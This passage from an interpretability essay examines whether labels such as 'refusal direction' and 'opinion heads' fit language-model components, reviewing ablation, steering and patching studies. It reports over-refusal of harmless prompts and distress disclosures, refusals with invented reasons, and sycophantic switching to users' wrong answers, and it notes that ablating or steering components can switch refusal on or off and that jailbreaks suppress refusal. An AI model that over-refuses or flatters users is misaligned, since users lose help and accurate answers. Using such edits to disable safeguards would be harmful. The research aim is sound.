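Interventions can also make an important component seem to do nothing. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can switch off many attention heads in trained language models with little effect on performance. Some may be useless, but others may be redundant because several heads perform the same function at once.

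In self-repair, by contrast, the backup is inactive until another component stops working. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that when they ablated a component of a large language model, later components that were normally dormant could compensate for it.

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse a request is the sum of two contributions, 3 from component A and 1 from component B. When researchers ablate A, B's contribution rises to 3.5. The total falls only from 4 to 3.5, which suggests A hardly matters. To find A's direct contribution, they can ablate A while holding B at its normal value of 1. The total then falls to 1. This follows Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which requires everything else to stay fixed.

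Both results are correct. A developer who wants the model to stop refusing needs to know that ablating A will barely help. The larger effect, measured with B held fixed, is more useful to someone who wants to know what produces refusals in normal use. A separate problem is that holding B fixed puts the network in a state it might never reach by itself.

### Abnormal activations and controls

We may learn little about how a network normally works from its response to an activation it never normally has. Steering can easily produce such activations, and so can ablation. If a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 introduces a new state instead of just removing information. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on another prompt, is usually safer, but a value that is normal on its own may still be abnormal in combination with the network's other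 activations.

Researchers can check for this problem by varying the strength of an intervention. As a control, they should also add random vectors of the same length. The table gives invented results for harmless requests, assuming that activation along r averages 1 on harmless requests and 5 on harmful ones.

| Strength α | Refusals when adding r | Refusals when adding random vectors | Fluent replies when adding r |
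|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 2% | 100% |
| 4 | 85% | 3% | 99% |
| 8 | 90% | 8% | 80% |
| 16 | 40% | 35% | 10% |

The best evidence comes from α = 4, which raises activation on harmless requests to the level that harmful requests produce without intervention. At this strength, the model refuses far more often with r than with random vectors and still writes fluently. An experiment at α = 16 alone would have provided almost no evidence, because most replies at that strength are broken text, some of which the classifier labels as refusals, and r does hardly better than a random vector.

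Random vectors are a fairly weak control. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any direction the network uses, so a meaningful but irrelevant direction might have a much larger effect. A stronger control is the difference between the model's average activations on two unrelated sets of prompts, such as questions about cooking and questions about sport. If that vector also produced refusals at normal strengths, we could not attribute the effect to anything specific to r.

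A dose-response curve can also show the intervention strength at which a label stops being accurate, as it would for Hewitt's steering vector, whose effect changed with its strength.

### Which tests support which claims

None of these tests supports all four kinds of claim.

| Test | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The information is present, which a content claim requires | Whether the network uses it |
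| Steering at normal strengths, with control vectors | The causal claim that the component can produce the behaviour | Whether it does so in normal use |
| Ablation, with other behaviours measured | The causal claim that the ordinary behaviour depends on the component | Whether producing it is the component's job |
| Ablation with other components held fixed | The claim that the component contributes directly | Whether the model would compensate for its loss |
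| Swaps that match a high-level model on new inputs | A role claim, and part of a content claim | Whether a rival model or mapping does equally well |

A role claim in Cummins's sense covers both causes and effects, so it needs evidence from several rows. A claim about proper function also needs evidence from training. A content claim needs a standard for when a representation is mistaken, which swaps don't provide. Swaps can show that c passes on a signal that usually goes with harm, but not whether its activity on a harmless question is an error. An agent-level claim also needs evidence from the behaviour of the whole model.

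Developers may have to act before they have all this evidence. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful if it predicts misbehaviour, even when nobody knows whether the signal it uses is a cause. But a developer who wants to stop the misbehaviour by editing a component needs to know whether that component causes it.

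## Refusal in language models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in their activations. But according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can each cause refusals. We need to know how these directions differ and what they have in common before asking whether "the refusal direction" is an accurate name.

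### Eleven directions

Joad and colleagues made a detailed comparison. They took prompts that a chat model should decline from four public datasets and sorted them into eleven sets:

- six about safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice
- two about things the model can't do, including requests that treat it as human
- two with requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer
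- one from XSTest, a dataset for finding models that refuse too much

In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, the researchers derived a direction from each set in the usual way, using 32 prompts that the model refused and 32 that it answered.

They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is the dot product r₁·r₂. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Gemma, the cosines ranged from −0.06, between the directions for incomplete requests and XSTest, to 0.92, between those for hate speech and help with crimes. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6. Chance differences between samples don't explain why the directions differed this much, because directions from different samples of the same kind of prompt had average cosines of at least 0.97.

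The table shows the effect of adding some of these directions in Gemma. Half of the harmless test prompts were ones the model had wrongly refused before. Another language model classified the refusals of harmful prompts, and the last column gives the most common kind.

| Source of the direction | Harmless prompts refused, α = 60 | Harmless prompts refused, α = 100 | Commonest kind of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
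| Incomplete requests | 47% | 88% | Request unclear (76%) |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 66% | 97% | Inability (100%) |
| Requests the model can't carry out | 69% | 96% | Inability (100%) |
| XSTest | 96% | 98% | Harm or ethics (60%) |
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% | Harm or ethics (88%) |
| Professional advice | 100% | 100% | Harm or ethics (100%) |

At α = 100, all the directions had nearly the same effect on how often Gemma refused. In each of the other two models, ten of the eleven directions made the model refuse at least 85% of both harmful and harmless prompts. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests. In Qwen, it left the refusal rate at about half, the same as without steering.

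Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, but the evidence that most of these directions can cause refusals is stronger than the evidence that they do so equally well. When refusal rates are near 100%, they can't differ much between directions, and at α = 60 they differed a good deal.

The way the model refused differed more clearly between directions. When researchers asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma with the "human" direction replied that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. With a direction derived from inappropriate topics, it called the act illegal and morally reprehensible.

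Different directions could have the same effect because they share a component. Suppose each consists of 0.7 times a common direction s plus about 0.71 times something unrelated. Any two then have a cosine of 0.49, and adding 100 times either one adds 70 along s. This fits the typical pair, but not every pair. Two directions with that much of s in common would have a cosine of at least −0.02, even if their remaining parts were exact opposites. The directions for incomplete requests and XSTest have a cosine of −0.06, so later layers probably respond to more than one thing.

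### A shared core and a long tail

Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for what the eleven directions have in common. For each set, they scored the autoencoder's 16,384 latents by how closely each was associated with refusal, and kept the top 1,000. In layer 20 of Gemma, 893 latents were on all eleven lists, and only about 1,170 were on any list. They call the 893 shared latents a reusable core. The rest form a long tail associated with particular styles or topics, such as curt replies of "I don't understand" or legal disclaimers. On this account, the eleven directions are different mixtures of largely the same latents.

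The figure of 893 may overstate the size of the core. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) used an autoencoder of about this size on the same layer of the same model, and only about 91 of its latents were active on a typical token. Fewer than 1,000 latents may therefore have scored above zero. If so, latents tied at zero would have filled the rest of each list, and they may have been the same ones every time. Ten of the eleven sets also shared one pool of harmless prompts, so anything unusual about that pool would affect all ten lists.

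Joad and colleagues ran a steering test that doesn't depend on this count. For each set, they averaged the directions of just the ten highest-ranked latents and added the result to the model's activations. Refusals rose much as before, while randomly chosen latents had far weaker effects.

It is less clear what the core latents represent. A language model labelled them, and the labels changed with the dataset. One latent was labelled "Missing-input/external-content requests" on all the data together, but "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime. The latent may track something common to both, such as a request the model is about to decline, or the labels may mostly describe the datasets.

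### Refusals that keep going but change their reasons

Khindkar and Povarova changed the wording of a model's refusals while holding the decision to refuse fixed. They asked Gemma 2 9B ten questions about itself that it normally declines to answer, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. They then added a direction that separates harmful prompts from neutral ones, and counted words like "dangerous" and "illegal" in the replies.

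The intervention raised the rate of such words from 2.55 per 100 tokens to 10.37 at the highest strength, which was twice the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. Random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it now wrote that it would not help anyone cause harm. In the opposite test, a direction for questions about the model itself raised the rate of phrases like "as a language model" on harmful prompts from 0.21 to only 2.75 per 100 tokens.

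Activating groups of latents associated with harm made the model refuse eight of 50 ordinary questions, while activating groups of random latents caused no refusals in 150 trials. The model gave invented reasons for refusing. For example, when asked about learning Spanish, it called this "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

The samples are small and come from one family of models, but the random controls make the main result fairly convincing. It weakens the case for treating a model's stated reason for refusing as evidence of why it refused, because the model gave a safety reason for refusing the question on Spanish even though the question had not changed.

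### Ambiguity, ignorance and distress

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm as causes, using pairs of prompts that differ in one slot. For example, "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous, but adding "2006" before "film" makes it clear. Other pairs swapped a real novel for an invented one, or a harmful action for a harmless one. They derived a direction for each cause from 64 pairs.

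In Qwen3-4B, adding any of the three directions made the model decline more often, while adding random vectors had no effect. The directions were much further apart than most of those that Joad and colleagues found. Their cosines, measured where each worked best, were between 0.09 and 0.19. Random vectors in this model's 2,560 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the three directions overlap, but only a little. Moving the activation by 16 along the harm direction moves it by only about 3 along the missing-knowledge direction.

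Even so, changing activations along one direction often affected the other kinds of abstention. The directions for harm and missing knowledge each affected both of the other kinds, but the direction for ambiguity affected only one other kind, abstention due to missing knowledge. Itai and colleagues say that what the directions represent is unresolved.

Their method also casts some doubt on older results. Directions derived from matched pairs had larger effects than those from separate harmful and harmless datasets, which differ in topic and style as well as in harm. Differences in the prompts' topics may also explain some of the distance between the directions that Joad and colleagues found.

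Son and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and separate effects. Adding either a knowledge direction or a safety direction generally made the models refuse prompts they normally accept, much more often in Llama and slightly more often in Gemma. The choice of direction also influenced the reason the model gave for refusing.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts. Most were expressing distress, not asking for help to harm themselves. Phi-4-mini still refused or deflected between 21% and 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. The researchers then built a direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, none of which concerned suicide. This direction predicted which disclosures models would refuse, and interventions suggested that it contributed to the refusals.

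### How hard researchers have to push

The strength needed to induce a refusal varies widely between models. Joad and colleagues used a strength (α) forty times as large in Gemma as in Llama, with Qwen in between. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, also found that the strengths that worked differed by an order of magnitude across three small models. Much of this variation reflects the size of the models' activations, since the same α has less effect on larger activations. Strength is better stated as a fraction of an activation's normal length, or of the natural difference between two kinds of prompt.

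Kazei studied factual questions that the models answered wrongly. In Qwen3-1.7B, three methods of finding a refusal direction gave vectors between 50 and 81 degrees apart, all with much the same effect. Pushing the activation along one of them by about 0.9 times its normal length made 97% of the replies open like a refusal, usually with phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only 30% were refusals. In the others, the model went on to answer.

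Kazei then made the model begin its replies with those words, without pushing the activations. About a third of the replies became refusals, the same as with any of the pushes. So in this model, the direction seems to affect little beyond how the reply starts. When Kazei pushed the model on questions it could answer, about half of the replies still contained the right answer after the hesitant opening.

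In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, a push of roughly a third of the normal length turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for pushes in random directions. Much larger pushes raised this to 87%, but they are weaker evidence because they took the network far outside its normal range. In Llama 3.2 3B, only twelve questions were suitable for the test, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

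### Alarming words

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how a single alarming word changes a model's activations. They took 24 pairs of an alarming and a neutral word, such as "bomb" and "garden", and added each word to the end of 96 prompts. For each prompt and pair, they subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the alarming one, both taken just before the reply. They averaged these differences to get one direction per model. On prompts and words that they hadn't used to find the direction, the alarming word moved the activation the expected way in 95% of cases.

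They tested the direction in eight models from four families. Adding 1.5 times the average shift to clean text increased refusals by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Random directions of the same length changed refusals by at most 2 points. As a stronger control, they enlarged random directions until these disturbed the model's next-word predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did. The real direction still had the larger effect on refusals in all eight models.

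Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each of 71,583 words moved Qwen3.5-4B along its direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes moved it furthest. The researchers then added the ten strongest words, one at a time, to harmless prompts that the model refused less than 1% of the time. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher with these words than with neutral words.

The results leave open whether the direction represents harmful requests or alarming words, as with the hypothetical component that responded to both. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of what the user wanted. It may have misread a harmless request as harmful, and the direction may have represented that perceived harm. The computation fits this reading somewhat better than the alarming-words reading. Later MLPs wrote 73% of the shift, while attention that read the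 word directly contributed 1%, so the direction doesn't simply copy a signal from the word.

### Judging harm and refusing

If a model represents harm and the decision to refuse in different places, we can ask which one a given direction tracks. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found harmfulness represented at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at a later position. *Minionese* adds that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

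Several later studies report the same separation between harm and refusal. In the open model GPT-OSS, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions. The harm direction clearly distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, with averages five standard deviations apart. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a weak harm signal that peaked at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing up to layer 18. The cosine between the two never exceeded 0.10.

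Harm can influence refusal even when the cosine between their directions is low. Suppose harm lies along h = (1, 0) and refusal along r = (0, 1), and a layer adds 2(x·h)r to its input x. An activation of (3, 0) then becomes (3, 6), so harm entirely determines refusal even though the two directions are at right angles. Only an intervention can show whether a real network works like this, and the answer seems to depend on the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models and found causal evidence that refusal depends on harm in one, and correlational evidence in another. In a third, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

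The standard method for finding a refusal direction mixes harm and refusal, but Joad and colleagues also derived directions from prompts that separate the two. The cosine similarity with the standard direction was only about 0.10 for a direction for refusal among harmless prompts, and 0.47 for one among harmful prompts. They conclude that the standard direction reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts rather than a generic refusal axis. They had few wrongly refused harmless prompts, but directions from separate samples of these agreed fairly well (0.77), so noise alone is unlikely to explain the low cosine for harmless prompts.

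*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that a safety-trained model may answer a disguised harmful request either because it doesn't detect the harm or because it detects the harm but doesn't use that information. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, but the first problem calls for more or better safety data, while the second calls for changing how the model uses the information it already has.

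### Is there a compact pattern?

By Dennett's standard, the directions are part of a real pattern. We can predict that adding one vector at one strength will make a model decline hundreds of prompts it would otherwise have answered, and random vectors don't have this effect.

We need more than one direction to describe how the model declines, at least in Gemma. If we know which of the eleven directions Joad and colleagues added, and always guess the most common kind of refusal for that direction, we would be right about 86% of the time. If we always guess "harm or ethics", we would be right at most 55% of the time. In Llama, the corresponding figures are 71% and somewhere between 62% and 69%, so knowing the direction helps much less there. The best short description probably has one variable for whether the model declines and a few more for how, and the number may differ between models.

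### What training favoured

The history of these directions is much less clear. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and also to admit ignorance and ask for missing details. If a direction helps with all three, training may have preserved it for any of these reasons. According to Joad and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that base models, which have had no chat training, already refuse a substantial number of requests, and that refusal directions transfer between base and chat models. If so, safety training probably strengthened something that was already there. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their results do not show that safety training created their direction.

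In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to refuse harmful prompts. As a side effect, the probability that it refused an ordinary prompt rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. The researchers also measured how strongly a training step on one prompt affects the response to another. The effect was particularly strong between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. This suggests that the network processes these two kinds of prompt similarly, so training it to refuse the harmful ones also makes it refuse the harmless ones.

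That explains a behaviour and not a direction. To establish the proper function of r, researchers would need similar evidence about r itself.

### A switch that many reasons can throw

The functional definition of refusal has four clauses, which cover what causes the state, whether it makes compliance less likely, whether it leads to an explanation, and whether context can override it. There is strong evidence that the state makes compliance less likely, although in Kazei's smallest model the direction mostly affected the opening words of the response. The evidence that it leads to an explanation is also fairly good, since the directions influence the reasons models give, though those reasons can be false.

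The best evidence for the fourth clause comes from Goel and colleagues. When they gave models instructions that clinicians had written for responding to suicidal disclosures, the models refused less often and gave less risky responses. Activation along the refusal direction also fell in the two models used for interventions, which suggests that the instructions acted at least partly before the switch. None of these studies tested the more basic case of a system prompt that permits an otherwise disallowed request.

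The first clause is the most problematic. Signs that a request is disallowed typically activate the direction, but it also predicts refusals of people in distress, and a stray alarming word is enough to move a model's activations along a similar direction. Part of the same mechanism is also involved when a model declines to answer because it doesn't know. The component therefore seems more like a switch near the end of several different routes than a state of refusing something because it is harmful. Its activation alone doesn't show which route led to it.

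### A better label

The claim that refusal directions can cause models to decline requests is well supported. In many models, adding such a direction at a suitable strength makes the model decline, while adding a control vector does not. It is also reasonable to say that activation along some of these directions is a common step in the process that leads a model to decline. The word "refusal" implies more, because refusing normally involves treating something about the request as a reason.

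The content claim that the direction represents harm isn't justified, and a separate direction earlier in the network is a better candidate. The agent-level claim needs evidence about the whole model's reasons. The experiment with the question about Spanish shows that the direction can produce the words of a refusal even when there is no good reason to refuse.

"Declining direction" would be a more accurate name, together with the model, layer and prompts that researchers used to find it. For Kazei's direction in Qwen3-1.7B, even "declining" is too strong, and "refusal-opening direction" fits better. If a company built a monitor on one of these directions and labeled its alerts "harmful request", it might treat a suicidal user as a threat. From the label "declining", the company would learn only that the model is about to turn someone away, and a person would still have to find out why.

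## Deference to users in language models

Most experiments on deference study a behaviour researchers call sycophancy, in which a model answers a factual question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer after the user states it. Few of these experiments try to distinguish yielding to the user's authority from treating the user's statement as evidence.

### Swapping activations between prompts

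In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions. Before each question, they put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong answer. The models chose that wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

They then ran Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions with and without the opinion and swapped activations between the two runs. Moving the activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it cut agreement by 36%. The opposite swap raised the agreement rate to 47%, even though the prompt in that run didn't contain the opinion.

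The swap confirms that the user's opinion changes the answer but doesn't show how. Wang and colleagues made the swap at the layer where the two runs differed most, which in Llama was layer 32, the last one. The network computes its answer directly from that layer's activation, so swapping the activation is nearly the same as swapping the answers. The logit lens was more informative. This method converts each layer's activation into scores for the possible answers, as if the network stopped there. By this measure, the model began to favour the user's answer between layers 16 and 19.

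### From the user's opinion to the model's answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated taking in the user's opinion from retrieving an answer, two processes that the logit lens mixes together. They wrote three versions of each question. Suppose the correct answer is (D) helium.

- The plain prompt contains only the question and its four options.
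- The opinion prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen.
- The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but exchanges the letters of helium and hydrogen, so that (B) is now correct.

The model answers (B) to both altered prompts, but only the opinion prompt makes it defer. The researchers kept only questions where the model behaved this way.

They then replaced the activation at the last token of each altered prompt with the activation from the plain prompt, one layer at a time. To measure the effect, they took the model's score for (D) minus its score for (B), written Δ, and calculated

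(Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_plain − Δ_altered)

If Δ is 4 on the plain prompt, −2 on the altered one and 1 after patching, the result is 3/6, so the patch reversed half of the shift in preference.

In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the label-swapped prompt had almost no effect up to layer 16 but a large effect from layer 17, so the model seems to start retrieving its answer there. Patching the opinion prompt started to have an effect at about layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

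Chen and colleagues next patched individual attention heads. Some early heads mattered for the opinion prompts but hardly at all for the label-swapped ones. Replacing the output of just four of these "opinion heads" reduced agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma models, the signal was spread across more heads, and replacing ten reduced agreement to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively. Ablating a single head in Llama restored the correct answer on up to 44% of the opinion prompts and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most six percentage points.

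Mostly the same heads matter however the user states the opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the questions had no lettered options, when the user objected only after the model had answered, and when the user described the answer without using any of its words (e.g. "the lightest and most abundant element"). But when the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were the same. Several of the heads that mattered only in that case encoded the model's original, correct answer, which suggests they help to suppress it. So even agreement with users on factual questions has at least two mechanisms in this model.

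It is less clear what the opinion heads represent. Chen and colleagues moved a head's output from one question to an unrelated one and measured how much more likely the first question's wrong answer became. The opinion heads had only about a fifth of the effect of the later heads that retrieve answers. The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to something in the prompt, which later layers look up, rather than the answer "hydrogen" itself.

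Chen and colleagues also compared the chat model with its base model. Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same in both, but the chat model's ten strongest had effects more than twice as large as the same heads had in the base model. The later heads hardly changed. Chat training strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced, so it is unlikely that the heads first arose because they pleased users. The prompts in this comparison simply stated "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no convention about who "I" is. The heads responded to that too, so "opinion head" may be too narrow a name for something that responds to any asserted answer.

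### Does it matter who makes the claim?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models respond to users specifically. They took questions that four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had answered correctly, and attributed the same wrong answer to different sources. Every kind of source changed some answers, but experts, textbooks and a lookup tool changed far more than the user did, and an unnamed acquaintance changed somewhat fewer. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

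Earlier evidence on expertise is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether users called themselves beginners or professors. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that a wrong hint from a "Board-Certified Physician" reduced Llama's accuracy on medical questions to 15%, while the same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. Differences in the prompts could explain the conflicting results, since Wang and colleagues had users describe themselves before the question, whereas Joswin and colleagues described a third person after it.

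Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's wrong claim had about the same effect in both cases, and a separate task confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer. This is evidence against the idea that the models agree only when the user will see the answer. However, the instructions in both cases also said that only factual correctness would count, which may have weakened any reason to please the user. If training had rewarded agreement, the habit could also persist when the user would not see the answer.

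Models that are less likely to adopt a user's answer also tend to be less likely to adopt answers from other sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source gave the answer, the figures were 27% and 98%. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source gave the correct one, so these figures aren't rates of accepting falsehoods. Opus 5 therefore looks less sycophantic partly because it is less likely to change its answer, whoever suggests the change. System prompts that warned models against agreeing too readily with users also made them less likely to accept what other sources said.

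### Removing a thousand weights

To find out whether deference to users and updating on other sources share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed weights from two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They began with 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would increase the loss ℓ on those replies:

ℓ(w = 0) − ℓ ≈ −w ∂ℓ/∂w

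A large positive score means removing the weight would make the reply less likely. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero, out of several billion in the model.

Removing these weights reduced how often Llama gave in to users on new questions from 57.4% to 37.5%, and how often Qwen did from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network changed these rates by at most half a percentage point. Other abilities mostly survived. Llama's score on trivia questions fell only from 62.4% to 61.6%, and it could still learn the meanings of made-up labels from examples in the prompt. On these results alone, it would be reasonable to call the weights specific to deference.

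But Shapira and colleagues also tested claims from reliable sources, and they had not used these claims to choose the weights. The table shows how far each kind of claim moved the model towards the answer given in the claim, before and after the removal. The shifts are measured in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that answer.

| Claim | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
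| User gives a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| User gives the correct answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Reliable source gives the correct answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, removing the weights reduced the influence of reliable sources slightly more than the influence of users. Suppose Llama gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and a textbook then supports that answer. In the original model, a log-odds shift of 6.14 would raise the probability to 82%. In the edited model, a shift of 2.86 would raise it only to 15%, so the model would usually still answer incorrectly.

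The researchers then chose a new set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. The original set contained 38.8% of these weights in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of giving in to users, the overlap was 84.7% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen. Weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped with the original set by 1% or less. Deference to users and updating on reliable sources thus share some weights, though other weights may be specific to one or the other.

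### What to call such a component

A component can pass a test of necessity for deference and still have a wider function. The 1,000 weights also passed a test of specificity when researchers compared deference with trivia, programming and reading comprehension, but failed it when they compared deference with accepting a textbook's correction. How well the evidence supports a label such as "deference" therefore depends on which other behaviours researchers measured. The most informative comparisons are with the behaviours most likely to share steps with deference. For factual agreement, these are other situations in which a model has a reason to change its answer.

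*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few attention heads in the middle layers control whether a passage arguing for a wrong answer persuades a model. In a Llama 3 model, one head in layer 17 was especially important. Restoring only this head's attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 points for restoring its whole output. The head copies whichever option it attends to, even when nobody is trying to persuade the model. A persuasive passage affects earlier layers, which change where the head attends. "Persuasion head" would therefore be too narrow a label, although anyone who had tested the head only on persuasive passages might have chosen it.

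Chen and colleagues' opinion heads are better candidates for a role in deference, because they matter much less when the model only has to track a changed label. But Chen and colleagues accept that a head that carries an opinion may also have other functions. Their main experiments attributed every claim to the user, so to justify the name "opinion heads", someone would need to patch the same heads when the claim comes from a textbook or a tool.

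Another test is to move a component's activation into a different prompt. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied heads that models need for simple calculations. Ablating one head in Qwen damaged the model's answers to questions about adding times, and restoring the head's activation repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved the activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This made the answer to the addition more likely, but an activation from a prompt with the same calculation as the subtraction prompt raised its likelihood even more. The head appears to carry broad information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

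However, failing this test doesn't always count against a label. The opinion heads also have little effect in a different prompt, but we should expect that of a pointer, just as a page number is useless in a different book.

The function has limits. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and excessive praise lie along different directions, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others. Shapira and colleagues' results for praise fit this, since removing the 1,000 weights left Llama's rate of overly positive feedback almost unchanged, at 49.9% compared with 49.4%. The weights therefore don't support a general tendency to please. The finding about genuine agreement is consistent with the wider function, because a model can agree with a user who is right without changing its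 answer.

### Is deference just updating?

Shapira and colleagues suggest that factual sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives too much weight to what the user says. The idea is reasonable, since a user's opinion is usually some evidence. *BASIL* (2025) makes the related point that it may be rational for a model to change its answer after a user states a view.

We can estimate how much weight would be appropriate. Suppose a question has four options, and a source is right with probability p and otherwise equally likely to name any of the three wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the source's claim should multiply the odds of the answer it names by

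3p / (1 − p)

A source that is right 90% of the time should multiply the odds of its answer by 27, which is a shift of 3.3 in log-odds. Llama's shift of 5.59 towards a user's wrong answer would be appropriate only if users were right about 99% of the time, and Qwen's shift of 16.37 only if they made about one mistake in four million answers. Shapira and colleagues don't assume that models follow Bayes' rule, and a model's probabilities may be badly calibrated. Still, it seems accurate to say that both models give users "too much weight." Llama also seems to give reliable sources too much weight, since its shift of 6.49 would be appropriate only for a source that is right 99.5% of the time.

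Some results fit the updating account less well. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving a wrong claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end increased agreement by up to 9.9 percentage points, although the claim contained no new information. Shapira and colleagues tested sentences such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", which give no evidence that B is correct. Llama's answers followed these sentences 57.7% of the time and Qwen's 73.6%, at least as often as when the user claimed to believe the answer. Removing the 1,000 weights reduced the rates to 38.7% and 36.0%.

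So these weights may help the model adopt any answer that the prompt singles out, whether or not the prompt gives good evidence for it. They seem to matter less, at least in Llama, when the user expresses doubt without naming an alternative. Removing them reduced the effect of the user's message by only 11% when the user merely questioned a correct answer, compared with 35% when the user named a wrong one. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that "Are you sure?" involves different heads.

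Joswin and colleagues looked for a general "trust more" direction and concluded that none exists. For each question, they subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with the physician's hint. Adding this difference to the activation for the same question without the hint reproduced between 63% and 82% of the changed answers. The average difference over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector. But the hints named different letters on different questions. If each difference mostly encodes which letter the hint named, those parts will largely cancel out in the average, and any weaker trust signal that remains might be too small to change answers alone. Averaging separately for each letter would be a fairer test.

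They also conclude that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the network. They trained probes to predict the correct answer from activations recorded without hints, and after a hint the probes' accuracy fell to about 5%, well below chance. But when the model answers correctly, the correct answer is also the one it is about to give, so the probes may have learned to detect the model's choice. In one of their examples, the model still worked out the right medical facts after the hint and then picked an option that contradicted them, so some of its knowledge had evidently survived.

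### Which instructions a model obeys

Conflicts between instructions come closer to the question of authority, because they concern what the model should do rather than what is true. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt and a user message with incompatible demands, such as replying in JSON (a data format) or in plain text. Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the system prompt in only 10% of cases. A probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of prompt.

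In a smaller test with four conflicts, adding a vector at layer 12 raised obedience to the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The vector was the average of four probes, one for each conflict. Another direction separated the two outcomes better but raised obedience only to 15.6%, so separating the outcomes well didn't make a direction useful for steering.

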